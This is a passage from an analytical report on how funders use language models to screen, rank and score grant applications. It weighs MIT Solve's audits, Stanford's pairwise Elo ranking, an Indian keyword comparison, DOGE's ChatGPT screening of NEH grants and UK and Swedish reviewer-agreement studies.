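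Bare verdicts helped even though GPT-4 agreed little with unaided screeners. GPT-4 may have been right about the prototypes and the technology, and hurried students may have missed these points. Or the verdicts may have helped only by making screeners stricter. Unaided screeners passed 68% of applications, although Solve normally passes about half. If the expert panel was stricter than the screeners, almost any push towards rejection would have brought them closer to the panel's decisions, and a harder push could have made them reject too many applications. The researchers could have tested this with a fourth group that got no AI advice but knew that about half of the applications should fail.

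Their explanation of the harm, as Wright quotes it, is that people accept a persuasive text instead of checking for themselves, and then make fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice from the model. The reasons also seem to offer more insight than they do. GPT-4 writes them as it writes any other text, producing a plausible case for a verdict, so a screener who finds the case convincing has learned little about whether the verdict is right.

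GPT-4 is an old model now, and a newer one would probably give better verdicts, but it could also make people less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as AI improves. They let it replace their judgement instead of adding to it, and a team with a very good tool can make worse decisions than one with a mediocre tool. If a funder keeps people in the process to catch the AI's mistakes, they may catch a smaller share of them as the mistakes become rarer.

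Lane and colleagues suggest wording the model's reasons more tentatively on subjective questions, and the newest version of the work proposes giving arguments both for and against an application. In interviews after the experiment, several screeners said they would rather form an opinion before seeing the AI's. That would probably help, but it takes more time, and funders usually want the tool to save time.

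### Solve's 2025 competitions

In 2025, Solve put into regular use a screening tool that gives every application a "passing probability". The tool automatically passes applications with a high probability and fails those with a low one, and staff decide the rest. Fast Company reported in February 2026 that the tool had passed 43% of 2,901 applications, failed 16% and left 41% to staff.

According to MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*, screening every application by hand would have taken more than 190 hours, or about four minutes each, and the tool halved that time. The saving came from applications that nobody had to screen. As Wagh and Hanna note, AI advice hadn't made people much faster at judging a single application, although the experiment used a timer, which gave them little chance to work faster. If the 41% of applications left for people had taken the average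 time each, the saving would have been 59%. It was smaller presumably because those applications were harder than average, or because people spent some of the time checking the tool.

MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes such a check. Staff reviewed 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed by itself, and agreed with it on 70, or 88%. This figure isn't comparable with the 54% in the experiment, because the developers had tuned the tool in the meantime and the audit left out all the uncertain cases, where disagreement is most likely.

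In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool passed an application that people would have failed, which is the safer kind of mistake. In the other two, the tool failed an application that people passed. On a second look, staff decided that the tool was right about one of them. The other was a false negative, though reviewers thought it wouldn't have reached the semifinals anyway.

One false negative is encouraging, but the audit was small. If Solve drew the 80 applications in proportion to the tool's decisions, the tool had rejected only about 22 of them. One mistake in 22 would mean about 20 wrongful rejections among the 460 rejected applications, but with so few cases the true number could easily be close to zero or several times as high. Solve could get a better estimate by having staff read a larger sample of the rejected applications without knowing the tool's decisions.

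People rejected most of the applications that the tool had left to them, from 59% in the economic prosperity competition to 73% in health. Only 3% of this group reached the semifinals, or roughly one in ten of those that people had let through, and under 1% became finalists or winners. MIT Solve concludes that it could save more time by letting the tool reject more applications by itself. But under 1% of 1,190 could still be as many as eleven finalists or winners, which are the applications the competition is meant to find. Solve can estimate the risk by checking its records for the passing probabilities of the finalists in this group. If they were all near the top of the range, a slightly stricter cut-off would not have rejected any of them.

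The audit also adds to the doubts about written reasons. In 53% of the cases where both the tool and staff had failed an application, staff thought at least one of the tool's reasons was wrong. The most common mistakes concerned how well a project fitted the competition and how it used technology. Those are the third and fourth questions on Solve's list, which its staff call objective. The tool's longer explanations did better. Staff considered 63% of them clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, but Solve decided it wasn't ready to send any.

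A tool can therefore reach the same verdict as people but give the wrong reasons for it. This may not matter much for sorting applications, but it matters a great deal if a screener uses those reasons to decide whether to trust the verdict, or if a rejected applicant uses them to improve the project.

### Stanford Impact Labs: ranking by comparison

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, has a harder task for its model. It receives more than 70 letters of interest a year, and there are few rules to check. General reviewers (academics, practitioners and staff) read all the letters and shortlist about 15, which specialists then examine in depth. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes an attempt to produce the shortlist with AI.

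The system uses several AI agents. Some review the literature around a proposal, and others assess the proposal from an academic's or a practitioner's point of view. In early tests, these analyses of single proposals weren't enough to support a decision, so the developers had a final agent read the material on two proposals at a time, choose the stronger one and explain why. Comparing proposals forces a choice even when both would get the same score.

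The tournament had more than a thousand such matches. With 70 proposals there are 2,415 possible pairs, so a thousand matches would cover fewer than half of them but still give each proposal about 29 opponents. The system turned the results into a ranking with the Elo method, which chess federations use to rate players. In the usual chess version, the expected result for proposal A against proposal B depends on their current ratings, *R*:

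E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K limits how much a rating can change in one match. With K at 32, a proposal gains 16 points for beating an equally rated one and 24 for beating one rated 200 points higher, because that result was less expected. The method smooths out single odd verdicts, but if the agent prefers a certain style of proposal, that preference will affect match after match and skew the ranking.

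The whole exercise took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the normal process.

### Different shortlists, equally good at finding winners

The funder backtested the system on more than 200 applications from four years. It measured how well the general reviewers' rankings had predicted which projects it eventually funded, then did the same for the AI's rankings. The AI picked out the funded projects about as well as the reviewers did, but it would have shortlisted a somewhat different set of proposals.

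These two findings are compatible because most shortlisted proposals never get a grant. Suppose the reviewers and the AI each shortlist 15 out of 70 proposals, and the funder later gives grants to four of the reviewers' 15. If the AI's list contains the same four, the two lists include equally many funded projects. The other 11 places on each list go to proposals that the funder turned down or never considered, and the two lists could have few of these in common. A second group of human reviewers would probably have filled those places differently too, given how often reviewers disagree about good proposals. Without a second group, the funder can't tell whether the AI's shortlist differed from the reviewers' any more than another group's would have.

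The comparison is also slightly biased against the AI, because only projects that people had shortlisted could win a grant. If the AI favoured a proposal that the reviewers had left out, the backtest counted this as a mistake, however good the project might have been. Stanford Impact Labs argues that such mismatches are "not necessarily concerning", since the AI could have detected something that people missed. That is possible, but nobody knows what those projects would have achieved.

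A backtest can also overstate how well a model picks winners. Projects that won grants may have left traces online, including announcements of the grant itself, and the model could have been trained on these or found them while reviewing the literature. A careful backtest has to rule this out.

The funder also saw signs that the AI's choices would affect some fields or methods more than others. It couldn't yet tell whether this was bias or an improvement on its reviewers' habits.

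In the 2025–26 round it therefore tried the system on new applications, which had no outcomes yet for a model to find. Reviewers worked as usual, and key decision-makers saw the AI's reports only shortly before they settled the shortlist. This is close to what the screeners at MIT Solve had asked for, because people had formed a view before they read the AI's reports. Many of the reports matched the funder's assessments. Others contained points that no reviewer had mentioned, and some of these points influenced decisions on borderline proposals. The reports later helped staff find suitable specialists and prepare interview questions.

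Those later uses carry little risk, since a poor interview question does no great harm. The reports' effect on borderline decisions is harder to assess. Someone undecided between two proposals is easy to persuade, and a well-argued report in favour of one will often decide the choice. The new points may have been good, but everyone who made the final choice could read the reports, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reports improved the shortlist.

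## Sorting by relevance in India and at the US humanities endowment

MIT Solve's tool often gave wrong reasons when judging whether a project fit a call, even though that sounds easier than judging the project's quality. Screening for relevance has gone much worse in two other cases. In India, a language model rejected more than half of the proposals that a funder's committee wanted experts to review. In the United States, officials used ChatGPT to look for grants they could cancel, and it linked Roman law and old concert recordings to diversity policy.

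### Keyword lists against a language model in India

Nagarajappa and colleagues, two of whom work at India's Department of Science and Technology, compared two ways of screening 959 proposals to a national research programme that favoured policy research over technology research. They checked both against the earlier decisions of a committee, which had selected 323 proposals (34%) and rejected the other 636. Selection meant only that a proposal went on to peer review, although the researchers sometimes call selected proposals "fundable".

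One method used keyword lists that the researchers wrote by hand to reflect the programme's priorities. Software converted each proposal to lower case, removed punctuation and very common words, and marked the proposal as relevant or not based on the keywords it found. The same text always gets the same result, and anyone can check which keywords led to it.

The researchers call this the TF-IDF method, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". TF-IDF is a standard way to measure how characteristic a word is of a text. In its usual form, it combines how often the word occurs in the text (*tf*) with how rare it is across the whole collection, where *N* is the number of texts and *df* is the number that contain the word:

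weight = tf × log(N / df)

A word that occurs in all 959 proposals, perhaps "research", gets a weight of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. For a word that occurs in only 96 of them, the natural logarithm is about 2.3, so its weight is about 6.9 in a proposal that uses it three times. But the researchers used these weights only to represent and explore the texts. The verdicts in their TF-IDF method came from keyword matches alone, as in a word search.

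In the other method, the researchers prompted a generative language model to decide whether a proposal's objectives matched a set of themes, and it could answer only "in" or "out". To keep the filter conservative, they also added fixed rules to exclude proposals containing certain phrases outside the programme's scope.

| | Keywords keep | Keywords reject | Model keeps | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
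| Committee selected | 255 | 68 | 148 | 175 | 323 |
| Committee rejected | 115 | 521 | 96 | 540 | 636 |
| Total | 370 | 589 | 244 | 715 | 959 |

The keywords had a recall of 79% and a precision of 69%, compared with 46% and 61% for the model. The model produced 19 fewer false positives than the keywords but 107 more false negatives. The gap in accuracy was smaller than the gap in recall, at 81% for the keywords and 72% for the model. Rejecting every proposal would have been 66% accurate.

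The keywords clearly did better than the model, but not well enough to reject proposals without human review. The committee wanted 68 of the 589 proposals that the keywords rejected, or about one in nine. Rejecting all 589 would make sense only if missing a good proposal were less than about eight times as bad as a needless review (521 / 68). For the model's rejections, the limit is about three times. A funder that considers a miss twenty times as bad should have someone read both sets of rejections.

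### Was it the model or the set-up?

Nagarajappa and colleagues blame the model's poor recall on conservative filtering. That must explain part of it, since the model kept 244 proposals and the keywords kept 370. But the model, as the researchers used it, was probably also bad at telling which proposals fitted. If they had loosened it until it also kept 370, it would have matched the keywords' recall only if the committee had selected 107 of the 126 added proposals, or 85%. The committee selected only 61% of the model's original picks, and the next ones in line would normally be worse.

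The exclusion rules may be partly responsible for that too, because they match fixed phrases regardless of the rest of the text. A rule excluding any proposal that mentioned "prototype development", for example, would also exclude a policy study of why publicly funded prototypes rarely reach the market. The researchers don't report how many of the 175 false negatives came from the rules and how many from the model's own answers. They could have found out by running the model again without the rules.

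Both methods worked mainly from the proposals' objectives, which may not have contained enough information to judge relevance. An objective such as "to assess the use of solar pumps by small farmers" could belong to a study of subsidies or to an engineering project, and a model would need the rest of the proposal to tell which. The keyword method had the same limitation, but it may have been less affected if policy researchers tend to use certain words when they state their aims.

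The paper doesn't name the model either. Nagarajappa and colleagues say they weren't trying to benchmark particular models, and they accept that performance may vary with the model and the prompt. That is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether the result applies to a leading model of 2026 or only to a small one that was already out of date. The researchers also tested only one set-up, so the study doesn't show how much a better prompt would have helped.

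The keywords may have had an unfair advantage, since the researchers don't report setting aside any proposals for a final test. If they adjusted the keyword lists after seeing which proposals the committee had selected, some of the 79% recall comes from words that happened to work on these 959 proposals and might not work on the next call. They could have avoided this by writing the lists from one year's call and testing them, unchanged, on another's.

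The committee's habits may also have favoured the keyword search. Nagarajappa and colleagues report that Indian programme officers are short of time and often screen proposals using informal rules of thumb. If the committee did the same and looked for familiar policy terms, a keyword search would match its decisions well even if it were no better at finding relevant research. The study did not use a second committee to measure how far people agree on what fits this programme.

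The two methods agreed on 645 proposals, or 67%. Two unrelated methods that kept the same numbers would have agreed on about 56%. Since the overlap was modest, a funder might do better to keep any proposal that either method keeps. That would have sent 464 proposals to the committee instead of 370. The 94 extra proposals could have included anywhere from none to all of the 68 that the keywords missed. The exact number is unknown because the paper doesn't break down the disagreements by the committee's verdict.

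One language model, with a restrictive set-up and little text to read, did worse than a word search. That result is too narrow to support the researchers' conclusion that well-designed keyword tools may be a more reliable basis for screening than general-purpose language models. The comparison is still useful because a keyword list costs almost nothing to run. A funder can easily use one as a baseline, and has little reason to pay for a language model that can't beat it. The researchers are also right that staff can audit and correct a keyword list much more easily than a model. But applicants can exploit a list once they know what is on it, and it misses relevant work described in unexpected words.

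### ChatGPT at the National Endowment for the Humanities

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that has funded work in history, literature, philosophy and related subjects since 1965. Expert panels, staff and an advisory council normally review proposals before the chair decides. In 2025, officials from outside the agency used ChatGPT to help choose which existing NEH grants to cancel. Like anyone screening applications for relevance, they had to decide from a text whether a project belonged to a category.

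Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, heard the lawsuits that scholars' and writers' organisations brought over the cancellations. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated their connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the new administration's cost-cutting unit, took over the review. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging work in the humanities. One of them, Justin Fox, had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal",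 "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot".

Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted in each grant's description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" and adding a brief explanation. According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs, which has published the court exhibits, Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions and also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". At least two of the answers that McMahon quotes contain those phrases, so either ChatGPT didn't follow the instruction or Fox didn't always include it.

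ChatGPT received only the short description in the agency's spreadsheet. Fox and his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, didn't look at the applications, the reviewers' reports or the projects' websites. Fox never defined DEI for ChatGPT, and he testified that he didn't know how it understood the term.

He copied the answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose grants for cancellation. ACLS adds that he marked every grant that NEH staff had flagged as DEI, whether they rated it high or low. A flag from either source was therefore enough. By contrast, the "la Caixa" Foundation rejects a proposal only if three models and two people all agree.

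### Plastics, whales and veterans

In early April 2025, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. McMahon found that DOGE cancelled 1,057 of them solely because they were labelled DEI, a label that could come from staff ratings or from ChatGPT. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and it left only about 40 grants from the Biden years in place.

A "No" from ChatGPT therefore did little to protect a grant. Roughly 400 grants without a DEI label were cancelled because they dated from the previous administration, so for them the screen affected the recorded reason more than the outcome. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

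Many of the "Yes" answers fit no ordinary meaning of DEI. ChatGPT flagged an edition of ancient Rome's inscribed laws because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also flagged a history of how the plastics industry influenced American building codes, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a project to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. A whaling museum had described its planned exhibition as "inclusive", apparently meaning that it would welcome visitors, and ChatGPT treated the word as a sign of DEI principles, a mistake that a keyword search would also have made.

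McMahon chose these examples because they were absurd, so they don't show how often ChatGPT was wrong. That would be hard to measure even with a careful audit, because the officials disagreed about what counted as DEI. For example, ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans in Louisiana in 1873. McDonald testified that the film had nothing to do with DEI, which would make the flag a false positive, but Fox agreed with ChatGPT on the grounds that the film focused on a single race.

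ChatGPT's outputs for two military veterans' projects suggest that the mention of an ethnic group influenced the result. It returned "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans' experiences in several wars, and "No" for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read literature about war. The projects differed in other ways too, but ChatGPT's explanation for the "Yes" was that the series recognised Chinese American veterans. McMahon found hundreds of cases in which the explanation cited only a group's race, sex or similar characteristic.

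She also suggests that ChatGPT may have produced reasons to cancel grants because Fox's repeated requests implied that he wanted them. That is possible, but the wording of the question is a simpler explanation. Almost anything in the humanities relates to culture, history or the public, and "at all" meant that a faint connection was enough. Running the same descriptions through ChatGPT with a clear definition and without "at all" would show how much the wording mattered.

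### The government's defence and the ruling

Government lawyers argued that the cancellations were a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending (WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026). They also argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not the government's. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", which implies that a person reviewed them before deciding.

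McMahon found no evidence of such a review. Neither Fox nor the government could name a case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's explanation, disagreed with it and spared the grant. McDonald, whose name appeared on the cancellation letters, didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT. When lawyers showed him some of its explanations, he agreed that they didn't justify calling the projects DEI.

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful because they violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and because DOGE had no legal authority over the agency's grants. She rejected the attempt to blame the software, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters, but The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts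 to humanities grants were unconstitutional* notes that the government didn't have to pay out the money immediately. WTOP News reported that evening that it was unclear whether the government would appeal.

McMahon wrote that it didn't matter whether the classifications were coherent, because DOGE had set out to eliminate grants based on the ideas it thought they expressed. The government would therefore have lost even with a more accurate tool. Her constitutional arguments apply to the US government, not to private foundations, but any funder would find it hard to defend a rejection by pointing to a model's answer that nobody had checked.

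### Designing the question

In both cases, the question made rejection more likely. In India, the researchers made it hard to get the "yes" that kept a proposal, while at the NEH, Fox made it very easy to get the "yes" that marked a grant for cancellation. A funder worried about false negatives should word the question to make rejection less likely. If a "yes" keeps the proposal, the funder can safely ask whether it relates to the call at all. If a "yes" rejects it, the funder should ask whether the proposal is clearly outside the call.

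Better wording won't help much if the category is vague. Before using a model, a funder could write down what belongs in the category and what doesn't, with examples of both, and have two staff members sort the same 50 applications by that definition. If they disagree about many of them, there is no clear standard for the model to meet, and its agreement with either person means little. A clear definition matters even more for a funder looking for work on transformative AI, since nearly any computing project relates to it somehow.

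The category should also be one that a model can identify from the text. A short description usually gives a project's subject but not its approach. Approach mattered to the Indian programme because the same solar pump can feature in a policy study or an engineering project. DOGE said it was looking for projects that promoted DEI, but a two-sentence summary of a book on Black history doesn't show whether the book does that. When the text doesn't give the approach, a model is likely to classify the project by its subject instead.

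Giving the model the full application would help but isn't always necessary. A few sentences written to show relevance, such as the scope answer that Innovate UK asks for, may be more useful than a long abstract written for something else. A funder can also include "can't tell" as an output option and have staff read those applications in full.

A yes or no also doesn't show how close the decision was. If the Indian model had rated each proposal's fit from 1 to 10, the researchers could have lowered the pass mark until recall was acceptable, then counted how many extra proposals the committee would have to read. MIT Solve's passing probabilities allow this kind of adjustment.

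Whether the model gives its verdict or its reasoning first can also matter. A language model writes one word after another, so if it has to begin with "Yes" or "No", it gives a verdict before it has written any reasoning. The explanation that follows is then likely to support that verdict, even if the case for it is weak. Asking for the reasoning first, as MIT Solve did, allows the reasoning to affect the verdict.

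## Scoring quality at the UK research councils and in Sweden

The model in the Indian study only had to decide what a proposal was about. Scoring quality is harder because the judge has to decide whether the research is worth doing and whether the plan would work. Research councils need help with this. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) cites a personal communication that academics turn down nine in ten of UKRI's requests to review.

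### The UK test

Thelwall and colleagues tested models on 2,267 applications to four UK calls from 2023. The ESRC ran two of the calls, with 1,034 applications, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) ran the other two, with 1,233. All four calls accepted proposals on any topic in the council's field. The researchers had each reviewer's score, from 1 to 6, and, for shortlisted applications, the scores from 0 to 10 that panel members gave before meeting.

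Because applications are confidential, UKRI kept them on a cloud system it controlled and had cut off from the internet. The researchers could log in, but only UKRI's technical staff could install software, which sometimes wasn't practical. Commercial models such as ChatGPT run on their owners' computers, so using one would have meant sending the applications outside UKRI's system. UKRI therefore allowed only open-weight models, which a funder can download and run on its own machines.

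The largest open-weight models need expensive equipment, so the researchers chose six small and medium-sized ones. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other two, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

UKRI supplied only the sections on each project's vision and approach, while the reviewers had also read about the team, budget, ethics and data management. The researchers kept all of these criteria in the prompts because the approach section might cover some of them and because dropping any would have changed the task. The models therefore had to judge teams they had read almost nothing about, which probably lowered their agreement with the reviewers.

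One version of the prompt gave the councils' published criteria in detail, and the other gave little more than the headings. The researchers combined each version with five wordings of the request, such as "assess the application below" and "judge the funding grant application below", to make ten prompts per application. In every prompt, they defined each point on the six-point scale, mentioned that the application dated from 2023, and asked for a written assessment before the score.

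Averaging the ten scores cuts the variance of their chance errors to a tenth if those errors are independent. Small changes of wording add variety, since they can lead the model to draw on different parts of what it learned in training. The correlation between Gemma 3 27B's scores and the average reviewer score rose only slightly, from 0.24 with five runs to 0.26 with ten. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that a model makes every time, such as overrating fashionable topics.

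### High scores that barely differ

The models' scores could be higher and closer together than the reviewers'. In the larger ESRC call, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.09, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.83, while Gemma 3 27B's averaged 4.86, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the ESRC's old cut-off of 4.5 would reject about 69% of these applications on the reviewers' scores, but about 7% on Gemma's.

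Sandström and Thelwall observe that models tend to settle on one high score instead of applying the definition of each point on the scale. This probably happens for several reasons. Most applications to a national research council are competently written, and a model that misses the flaw in a plan will find only "very minor weaknesses", which is how the UK scale defines a 5. A model that can hardly tell proposals apart is also likely to give most of them its usual score. Averaging narrows the spread further, because high and low scores from different runs cancel out.

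### How good is a correlation of 0.26?

Gemma 3 27B did best overall. The smallest Gemma did much worse, and so did the two reasoning models, although those ran slowly and got only five prompts per application. The table gives average rank correlations across the four calls.

| Compared with | Gemma 3 27B | Another person in the same role |
|---|---|---|
| Average reviewer score | 0.26 | not reported |
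| Single reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Average panel score | 0.17 | not reported |
| Single panel member | 0.14 | 0.38 |

To make these numbers easier to interpret, Thelwall and colleagues also calculated Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Gemma's tau with the average reviewer score was between 0.15 and 0.22, depending on the call. Someone using Gemma's scores to pick the better of two applications would therefore agree with the reviewers between 57% (1.15 / 2) and 61% (1.22 / 2) of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

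That is a weak result, but it has to be read against the ceiling that noise in the reviewers' scores sets. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* reviewers who correlate with one another at *r*:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three reviewers and a correlation of 0.24 between reviewers, the reliability of their average score is 0.72 / 1.48, or about 0.49. The highest correlation a model could be expected to reach with that average is the square root of the reliability, about 0.70. Even a perfect judge of what reviewers as a group think would agree with the three reviewers on which of two applications is better only about 75% of the time.

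Gemma therefore scored 0.26 out of a possible 0.70. Dividing 0.26 by 0.70 gives 0.37, an estimate of how well Gemma's ranking would match the average view of a very large group of reviewers. The equivalent figure for a single human reviewer is about 0.49, the square root of 0.24. By this measure, Gemma is about three quarters as good as a single reviewer, even though it read only part of each application.

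Thelwall and colleagues note that Gemma's correlation with the reviewers' average score (0.26) is higher than the reviewers' correlation with one another (0.24). This comparison favours the model, because an average is easier to match than a single reviewer's score. In theory, a fourth reviewer would correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.34. The paper also makes a fairer comparison, between Gemma's correlation with single reviewers (0.19) and the reviewers' correlation with one another (0.24).

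### Using such scores

The researchers suggest that model scores could help identify the weakest proposals for early rejection. Suppose a council rejected the fifth of applications that Gemma scored lowest. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.26 means the council would lose about 11% of the applications in the reviewers' top fifth. Rejecting applications at random would lose 20%, and using one extra human reviewer's scores instead of Gemma's would lose about 8%.

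The "la Caixa" Foundation's models did much better in 2022, when they flagged about a fifth of the proposals but only one of the 80 or so that reached interviews. They were trained on the foundation's own past scores, which may explain much of the difference, though the proposals and the review process also differed.

Another suggestion is to replace one of three reviewers with a model. The average score of three reviewers should correlate at 0.70 with the average of a very large group of reviewers, and the average of two at 0.62. Two reviewers plus Gemma would reach about 0.67 if Gemma's errors are unrelated to theirs. The council would first have to spread out Gemma's scores, which vary so little that they would otherwise barely affect how applications rank.

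These estimates treat Gemma's errors as random, like a human reviewer's. But a council uses different reviewers for different applications, so their individual tastes partly cancel out over a whole call. A single model would apply the same tastes to every application. If it undervalued qualitative research, for example, it would do so in call after call, and its overall correlation with reviewers might still look respectable. The project behind the study also aims to examine effects on equality and to simulate adding model scores to the review process, according to the University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*

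The same problem weakens the researchers' more tentative idea that model scores could replace the lotteries some funders use to choose among good proposals. A model that agrees with reviewers on 58% of pairs does better than chance, but a lottery doesn't repeatedly disadvantage the same kind of applicant.

### Agreement with panel members

Gemma's scores agreed even less with the panel members' scores than with the reviewers'. In the smaller ESRC call, their correlations with three sets of panel scores were 0.00, 0.02 and 0.21.

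The comparison with the panel members' own agreement of 0.38 isn't quite fair. They agreed partly because they had all read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, whereas Gemma had seen neither. Each panel member also scores many applications in a call and may use the scale more consistently than someone who reviews only one. A fairer test would give Gemma the reviews too.

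Panels also score only the shortlisted applications, which are harder for any judge to rank. Thelwall and colleagues conclude that the correlations are too weak for a model to replace experts at the panel stage. That seems right even allowing for the unfair comparison, because a council gains little from a score that hardly distinguishes between strong applications.

### Swedish fellowships from 1994

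In Sweden, the public has a right to see official records, including old grant applications. This allowed Sandström and Thelwall to test models on 142 applications that young medical researchers had sent to the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1994. Reviewers had scored each applicant's research question, methods and competence from 0 to 4. Sandström and Thelwall scanned the paper forms, corrected the text by hand and removed personal information. They translated the Swedish texts into English with Gemma and checked the translations, then had six open-weight models score each application five times.

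Gemma 3 27B again had the highest correlation with the reviewers, 0.33, when it read only the title and summary. With the full text, its correlation fell to 0.24. Three of the other four models that could handle both versions also did better with summaries, and the fourth did equally well with either.

With only 142 applications, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.16 either way, and Sandström and Thelwall don't consider either version clearly better. Still, the full text contains the whole plan of work, so a model that could judge the plan should have done better with it. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are "pattern-based guesses". For example, a model may have learned which topics and methods reviewers in a field tend to like, and it could recognise those from a summary.

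Human scores agreed much more closely in Sweden than in the UK. Two panels had scored 26 of the Swedish applications, and their scores correlated at 0.62, almost twice Gemma's best result. The small sample makes this figure uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.81), and single reviewers would probably agree less than panels. Swedish medicine is a small field, so the reviewers may also have known some of the applicants, which could have affected the scores because fellowships depend heavily on the person.

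The models agreed with one another more than with the reviewers, at 0.34 compared with 0.22 on average. They seem to share preferences that the reviewers didn't have. A funder that uses a second model to check the first therefore gets a less independent opinion than it might expect.

These applications also show why agreement with reviewers can be the wrong goal. In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold analysed the same competition and found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get similar scores. A model that matched the 1994 scores perfectly would have reproduced that bias, so a fairer model would have appeared less accurate.

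### Comparing pairs at a neutron source

The highest correlations come from Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*. They work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where visiting scientists compete for time at the Spallation Neutron Source, which produces neutron beams for studying materials. The facility usually holds two rounds a year and receives more than 500 proposals in each. At most three experts score each proposal, and each expert reads at most nine, so two proposals often have no reviewer in common.

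Ding and colleagues took two-page proposals for three of the facility's instruments from 20 past rounds. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, compare every pair of proposals for the same instrument in the same round. The model first summarised both proposals, then compared them, and only then named a winner or declared a tie. The researchers turned the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each proposal a strength *s* and assumes that

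P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Under the Bradley–Terry method, a proposal with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. The Elo ratings at Stanford Impact Labs rest on the same assumption, but Elo updates the ratings after each match. Bradley–Terry fits all the results at once, so the order of the matches doesn't matter.

The number of pairs grows quickly as proposals are added, but each comparison costs less than half a cent. Ranking 30 proposals takes 435 comparisons and costs about $2. Ding and colleagues estimate that one human review costs about $55, so one review of each of the 30 proposals would cost roughly $1,650.

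The rank correlation with the human order ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and was typically around 0.6. This is far higher than the UK result, but the method of breaking ties inflates it somewhat. The researchers put proposals with the same human score in the model's order, and used the human scores to break ties in the model's ranking. If six proposals had the same human score, for example, the two rankings would automatically agree on their order.

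They also report that the correlations rise to at least 0.5 after they remove the 10% of proposals on which the two rankings differ most. Removing the largest disagreements would raise the correlation between almost any two rankings, so the increase is not evidence that the model ranks well. Comparing the rankings may still be a practical way to find proposals that a committee should look at again. Chance could explain some of the variation between rounds, because many rounds had only 30 to 50 proposals per instrument, and correlations from such small groups vary a lot.

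Even after allowing for the ties, the model probably did better here than Gemma did in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a stronger model, and proposals to use the same instrument are easier to compare than projects from all over the social sciences. Comparing pairs also avoids the bunching of scores. Ding and colleagues didn't also ask the model to score proposals one at a time, so we can't tell these explanations apart. They don't report how well the facility's reviewers agreed with one another, so we also don't know how closely a model could be expected to match them.

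The laboratory could use a commercial model because it protected confidentiality differently, sending the proposals only to providers that promise to keep no data after processing a request. A funder that accepts this promise can use stronger models than UKRI allowed, but it has to trust the provider.

### Tests of newer models

All the models in these three studies are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, and the UK and Swedish researchers chose it partly because a funder could run it on modest equipment. A current model would probably do better than 0.26 on the UK applications, but it couldn't get much above 0.70 because that limit comes from the reviewers.

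Most tests of newer models have been easier or smaller. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom, 2026) used 160 abstracts from a research meeting at a US children's hospital. Two senior researchers and three models (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) scored each abstract. On the overall score, agreement with the human reviewers was 0.55 for Claude, 0.50 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini.

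These figures aren't comparable with Gemma's 0.19 or 0.26, because they appear to give the reliability of an average of three raters, two people and a model. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 0.55 for three raters implies that agreement between two of them averages only about 0.29. The reported figures were lower for the significance and impact of the research, from 0.04 for Gemini to 0.31 for Claude, which is a bad sign for impact scoring.

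When the researchers sent ten abstracts in one request instead of one at a time, the models' scores were less inflated and agreed better with the human scores, probably because the models could compare the abstracts.

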